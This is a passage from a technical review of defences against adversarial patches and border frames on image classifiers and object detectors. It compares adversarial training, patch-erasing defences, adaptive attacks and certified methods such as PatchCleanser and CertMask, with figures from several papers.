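| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS | Faint noise | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
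| DN-DETR | Faint noise | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

PBCAT did best in all nine comparisons, and it lowered Faster R-CNN's precision on clean pictures by less than one point. Training on faint noise alone helped Faster R-CNN against every attack, but it made FCOS much worse against AdvPatch and did nothing for DN-DETR against the clothing.

Training Faster R-CNN on square patches alone left its precision at 35.4% against AdvPatch, slightly below ordinary training. Adding the faint noise raised this to 72.8%, and choosing tiles by their slopes raised it to 77.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that the noise helps because it covers the whole picture without destroying the objects in it. When they tried larger patches instead, the detector became less robust.

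The physical evidence is four videos of people in adversarial clothing. The defended detector detected the people in most frames, but the paper gives no rate. PBCAT's training patches stay inside object boxes and reach only a quarter of full strength, so these results don't show whether the defence works against a bright frame around the picture.

### Finding the patch and erasing it

Another approach leaves the model alone and cleans the picture first. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, relied on the fact that colours in a patch usually change sharply from one pixel to the next. Their method measures these changes and scales them so that the sharpest in the picture is 1. It then divides the picture into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels and ignores any block whose average is 0.1 or less. In the remaining blocks, it multiplies each pixel by

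$$1-\lambda g,$$

where $g$ is the scaled change and $\lambda$ is 2.3 in the strongest version. A pixel with $g = 0.3$ keeps 31% of its brightness, and one with $g = 0.5$ turns black.

Naseer and colleagues put LaVAN patches near the edges of ImageNet photographs, covering 2% of each picture. The patches reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 11.0%, and their defence raised it back to 70.9%. On clean photographs, the defence lowered accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points.

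Smoothing was also tested against an attacker who knew about it. This attacker ran the defence when computing the model's answer but skipped it when computing the gradients. That shortcut works if the defence barely changes the picture, but smoothing blackens much of a patch, so the gradients were misleading and the attack succeeded only 18% of the time.

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) tested a smoothing defence with an attack that computed gradients through the smoothing step. Accuracy with the same defence was 78% against an attacker who ignored it and 14% against this attack. For patches of 60 × 60 pixels, accuracy under this attack was 3%, even though the patches could go only in the corners.

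An attacker can often adapt to a rule for finding patches because the rule is just another calculation done before the model runs. The attacker can compute gradients through it, or add a penalty for the features it detects. A patch has to be smooth to get past Local Gradients Smoothing, and many attackers already make their patches smooth so that they still work when photographed. The survey *From Vulnerability to Robustness* lists adaptive attackers among the open challenges for patch defences.

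### What the 2025 re-evaluation changed

Earlier studies had usually tested each defence with their own choice of patches, detectors and measures. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences under the same conditions. The researchers made 94 patches with 13 attacks on 11 detectors, and pasted each patch into 1,000 pictures. Without a defence, average precision for detecting people was 30.7%. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, each raised it to about 76%.

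How accurately a defence located the patch turned out to be a poor guide to how well it stopped the attack, although some earlier studies had ranked defences this way. NAPGuard, a detector trained to find patches, located them best. NutNet was only average at this but left the attacker with the lowest success rate. It has learned to reconstruct ordinary pictures, and it erases the parts it reconstructs badly. A defence that erases patches can miss some of a patch and still break the pattern, or it can find the whole patch but also erase part of the person.

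Local Gradients Smoothing came fourth, ahead of several much newer methods, after Zheng and colleagues modified it to erase the regions it found instead of smoothing them. PAD did well on digital images but took about 30 seconds per picture. On 540 photographs of printed patches, many other defences did better than PAD because it often flagged people as patches.

The defences also reduced accuracy on clean pictures by different amounts. According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, NAPGuard lowered average precision by 0.02 points, NutNet by 3.3 and Local Gradients Smoothing by 6.1.

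Zheng and colleagues also conclude that natural-looking patches are harder to defend against, since most defences improved detection only slightly. But these patches did less damage when no defence was used. One dog-shaped patch left average precision at 73.5%, compared with 36.6% for an ordinary patch. NAPGuard raised these figures to 81.3% and 79.2%, so the dog-shaped patch was still the weaker attack.

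A bigger problem is that the main ranking assumes the attacker ignores the defence. Li and colleagues tested some of the same defences against an attacker who knew about them. The table compares the two sets of results for Faster R-CNN.

| Defence | Attacker ignores it (Zheng and colleagues) | Attacker knows it (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 37.3% |
| NAPGuard | 85.8% | 47.0% |
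| Local Gradients Smoothing | 80.6% | 24.1% |
| Ad-YOLO | 72.8% | 39.0% |
| Jedi | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| SAC | 65.8% | 57.1% |

The two best defences in the first column are among the three worst in the second, and Local Gradients Smoothing does worse than no defence. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the first averages several attacks and the second uses only AdvPatch. Jedi may have held up because it looks for dense, unpredictable detail, which Zheng and colleagues suggest an attacker can't remove without weakening the patch.

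A defence that scores well against one adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. SAC, which uses a network to mark the patch's pixels, kept 57.1% in the table, but Zheng and colleagues easily bypassed it with an adaptive attack from the paper that introduced SAC. PAD resisted the attack they designed for it, mainly because they could not trace gradients through the large segmentation model it uses. Local Gradients Smoothing also seemed safe until someone found a better way to compute its gradients.

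### PatchCleanser step by step

A certified defence comes with a proof of robustness. Chiang and colleagues published the first one for patches. Their method tracked the range of values that each number in the network could take for any patch content, but it was too slow for ImageNet. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a method that works with any classifier. It covers parts of the picture with blank masks and compares the classifier's answers.

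The masks have to be large enough and close enough together that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. On a strip of 10 pixels with a patch 2 pixels wide, three masks are enough if A blanks pixels 1 to 4, B blanks 4 to 7 and C blanks 7 to 10. In general, masks of width $m$ that start $s$ pixels apart cover any patch up to $m-s+1$ pixels wide, which here is $4-3+1=2$.

Suppose the strip shows a cat, and the attacker puts the patch on pixels 5 and 6, which only B covers.

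1. PatchCleanser runs the classifier once with each mask. A and C leave the patch visible, and both give "toaster". B removes it and gives "cat". If all three had agreed, PatchCleanser would have returned their answer and stopped.
2. PatchCleanser now checks each mask that disagreed with the majority. It keeps B in place and adds A, B and C in turn. The patch is already gone, so the answer is "cat" every time. Since these answers all agree, PatchCleanser returns "cat".
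3. If no minority answer had passed this check, PatchCleanser would have returned the majority answer.

The guarantee holds if the classifier gives the correct answer $y$ for the clean picture under every pair of masks:

$$f(x\odot m_i\odot m_j)=y \quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j .$$

In the example, there are six cases to check: A, B and C alone, and the pairs AB, AC and BC. If the classifier passes all six, no patch can change the final answer:

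- A wrong answer cannot win unanimously in the first round, because the mask that removes the patch gives the right one.
- A wrong minority answer cannot pass the second round, because one of the added masks removes the patch and brings back the right answer.
- If the majority answer is wrong, the right answer is in the minority. It passes the second round, so PatchCleanser returns it.

The argument doesn't depend on the patch's pattern, so knowing the defence doesn't help the attacker.

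### Clean and certified accuracy

For a 32 × 32 patch, which covers 2% of a 224 × 224 picture, PatchCleanser uses 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels and checks 666 cases to certify one picture. Xiang and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet photographs with a vision transformer. The defence lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 84.8% to 83.9%. Certified accuracy, the share of photographs with a guaranteed correct answer, was 62.1% for the 2% patch. It fell to 59.0% for a patch covering 3% of the picture and 20.5% for one covering a quarter. The defence took about two thirds of a second per picture.

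The guarantee covers a single patch no larger than the defender expected. The 62% figure comes from labelled test pictures, because checking the condition requires knowing the right answer. A user therefore can't tell whether the guarantee covers a new picture. *MRCert* (2026) tries to address this by certifying pictures that may already contain a patch.

PatchCleanser depends on the classifier recognising an object with part of it hidden. This is difficult with traffic signs because a mask over the centre can hide the number, and then a 30 sign looks the same as an 80 sign. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on German signs with patches covering 2.4% of the picture. With ordinary classifiers, it certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the signs. Training on signs covered by pairs of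 PatchCleanser's masks raised the figures to 53.5% and 60.0%.

That comparison probably exaggerates the gain. Xiang and colleagues' method normally includes some training on pictures with squares cut out, as Saxena and colleagues acknowledge, but the ordinary classifiers in the sign test had no such training.

### The best certified results of 2025 and 2026

The highest published certified accuracy for a 2% patch on ImageNet is 75.5%, which Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *CertMask* using a vision transformer. This is 13.4 points above PatchCleanser. CertMask uses only one round of masking and arranges the masks so that a fixed number, $k$, cover any patch. If the predictions on the masked images disagree, it returns a class that appears exactly $k$ times, or the most common class if there is none.

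The published proofs show that enough masks cover every patch, but not that this voting rule then gives the right answer. Suppose $k$ is 6, so that six masks remove the patch and give "cat". An attacker might design the patch so that one other masked picture also gives "cat" and the rest give "toaster". "Cat" now appears seven times, not six, so the rule returns the most common answer, "toaster". Nobody has shown that such a patch exists for a real classifier, but a certificate has to rule it out.

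Until someone proves the voting rule, PatchCleanser's 62.1% is a safer figure to rely on. Lyu and colleagues also cite 64.9% for MSGreedyCutout, which improves the classifier by training it on masked images.

Certified detection guarantees only a warning about the patch, whereas certified recovery guarantees the right answer (*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, 2025). Xiang and colleagues reached 74.3% on ImageNet with an older detection method, Minority Reports, again for a 2% patch. An attacker can make a detection system raise the alarm constantly, which is a serious problem if no person is available to take over.

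Certification also reduces everyday performance somewhat. Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences for object detectors against a single ordinary patch. On YOLOv3, these defences kept average precision at about 69%, compared with 87% for NutNet, which has no guarantee.

### Masks, crops and frames

PatchCleanser can defend against some borders. Xiang and colleagues built masks for every rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture, including a strip two pixels wide along a whole edge. Certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet photographs was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the patch had to be square. These results apply to a single strip, not to a frame on all four sides.

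Any rectangle that covers a full frame also covers the whole picture, which leaves the classifier nothing to classify. It follows from this geometry that the usual guarantee does not apply, even to a frame one pixel wide.

The masks do not have to be rectangles, however, and the defender knows where the frame is. A single mask in the shape of a frame of width $W$ covers every frame up to that width. The condition then reduces to one check:

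$$f(x\odot m_{\text{frame}})=y .$$

This amounts to cropping the picture. The model never receives the altered pixels, so they can't affect its answer, and certified accuracy against frames is the same as accuracy on cropped pictures. A defender who expects either a patch or a frame could add the frame-shaped mask to PatchCleanser's 36 square ones. That would raise the number of cases from 666 to 703, and the classifier would also have to correctly classify pictures missing both a square and the edge. Both points are inferences from Xiang and colleagues' proof, which allows masks of any shape.

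None of these studies measured how well cropping works against a trained frame. The nearest evidence comes from traffic signs. Saxena and colleagues' smaller classifier was wrong 2.1% of the time without a mask, about 3% with one mask near the edge, and 50% to 59% with one over the centre. But each mask covered only part of the edge, and the subject of most photographs is less neatly centred than a sign.

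Cropping 4 pixels from each side of a 224-pixel picture removes 7% of its area. In the video-upload case that Żołna and colleagues describe, the frame lies outside the original picture, so the site would lose nothing by cropping it. Cropping does more harm when the edge carries something the model needs, such as a caption or a pedestrian stepping in from the side. The crop has to apply to every picture and come after the attacker's last chance to alter it. If the site cropped only pictures that seemed to have a frame, the attacker could try to fool that check instead. An attacker who expects a crop can respond only by making the frame much thicker, as calculated earlier.

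A fixed crop will not remove a physical rim around a licence plate, because the rim moves with the plate.

### Frames and faint borders against other defences

Defences that search for a patch may struggle with a frame. NAPGuard marks patches with rectangular boxes, and a box around a frame would contain the whole picture. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that NAPGuard does worse on irregular shapes, but the evidence is weak. It scored 78.5% on one square patch and between 74.1% and 77.4% on three irregular ones, and the patches came from different attacks. The benchmark did not include frames.

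The published settings of Local Gradients Smoothing suggest that it could also miss thin frames. A frame one pixel wide fills only 15 of the 225 pixels in a block along the edge, so the block's average gradient can stay below the 0.1 threshold even if the frame's colours contrast sharply.

One defence, UDF, surrounds the picture with a trained border that is meant to make a detector more robust. In Li and colleagues' tests, it lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision on clean pictures from 96.2% to 69.1%. Against an attacker who knew about the defence, precision was 19.3%, about half that of an undefended detector under attack.

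Defences that look for conspicuous regions may miss faint borders. Suppose noise makes neighbouring pixels differ by 10 levels, and the sharpest edge elsewhere in the picture is 200 levels. The noise scores 0.05, half the threshold for Local Gradients Smoothing, so the defence leaves it unchanged. A strong patch whose neighbouring pixels differ by 100 levels would score 0.5. This is an inference, because none of these papers tested erasing defences on faint borders.

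Training on faint noise should protect better against faint borders than against patches. If no value in the border changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the altered picture belongs to the set $S$ used in $\ell_\infty$ training. This protection may not extend to the style-matched border described earlier, which does not keep each pixel close to its original value.

A crop removes faint and bright borders equally well, because it depends only on where the pixels are. But faint borders have to be wider to work, so more of the picture has to be cropped. Removing Alrasheedi and Zhong's 20-pixel border would take away nearly a third of the picture.
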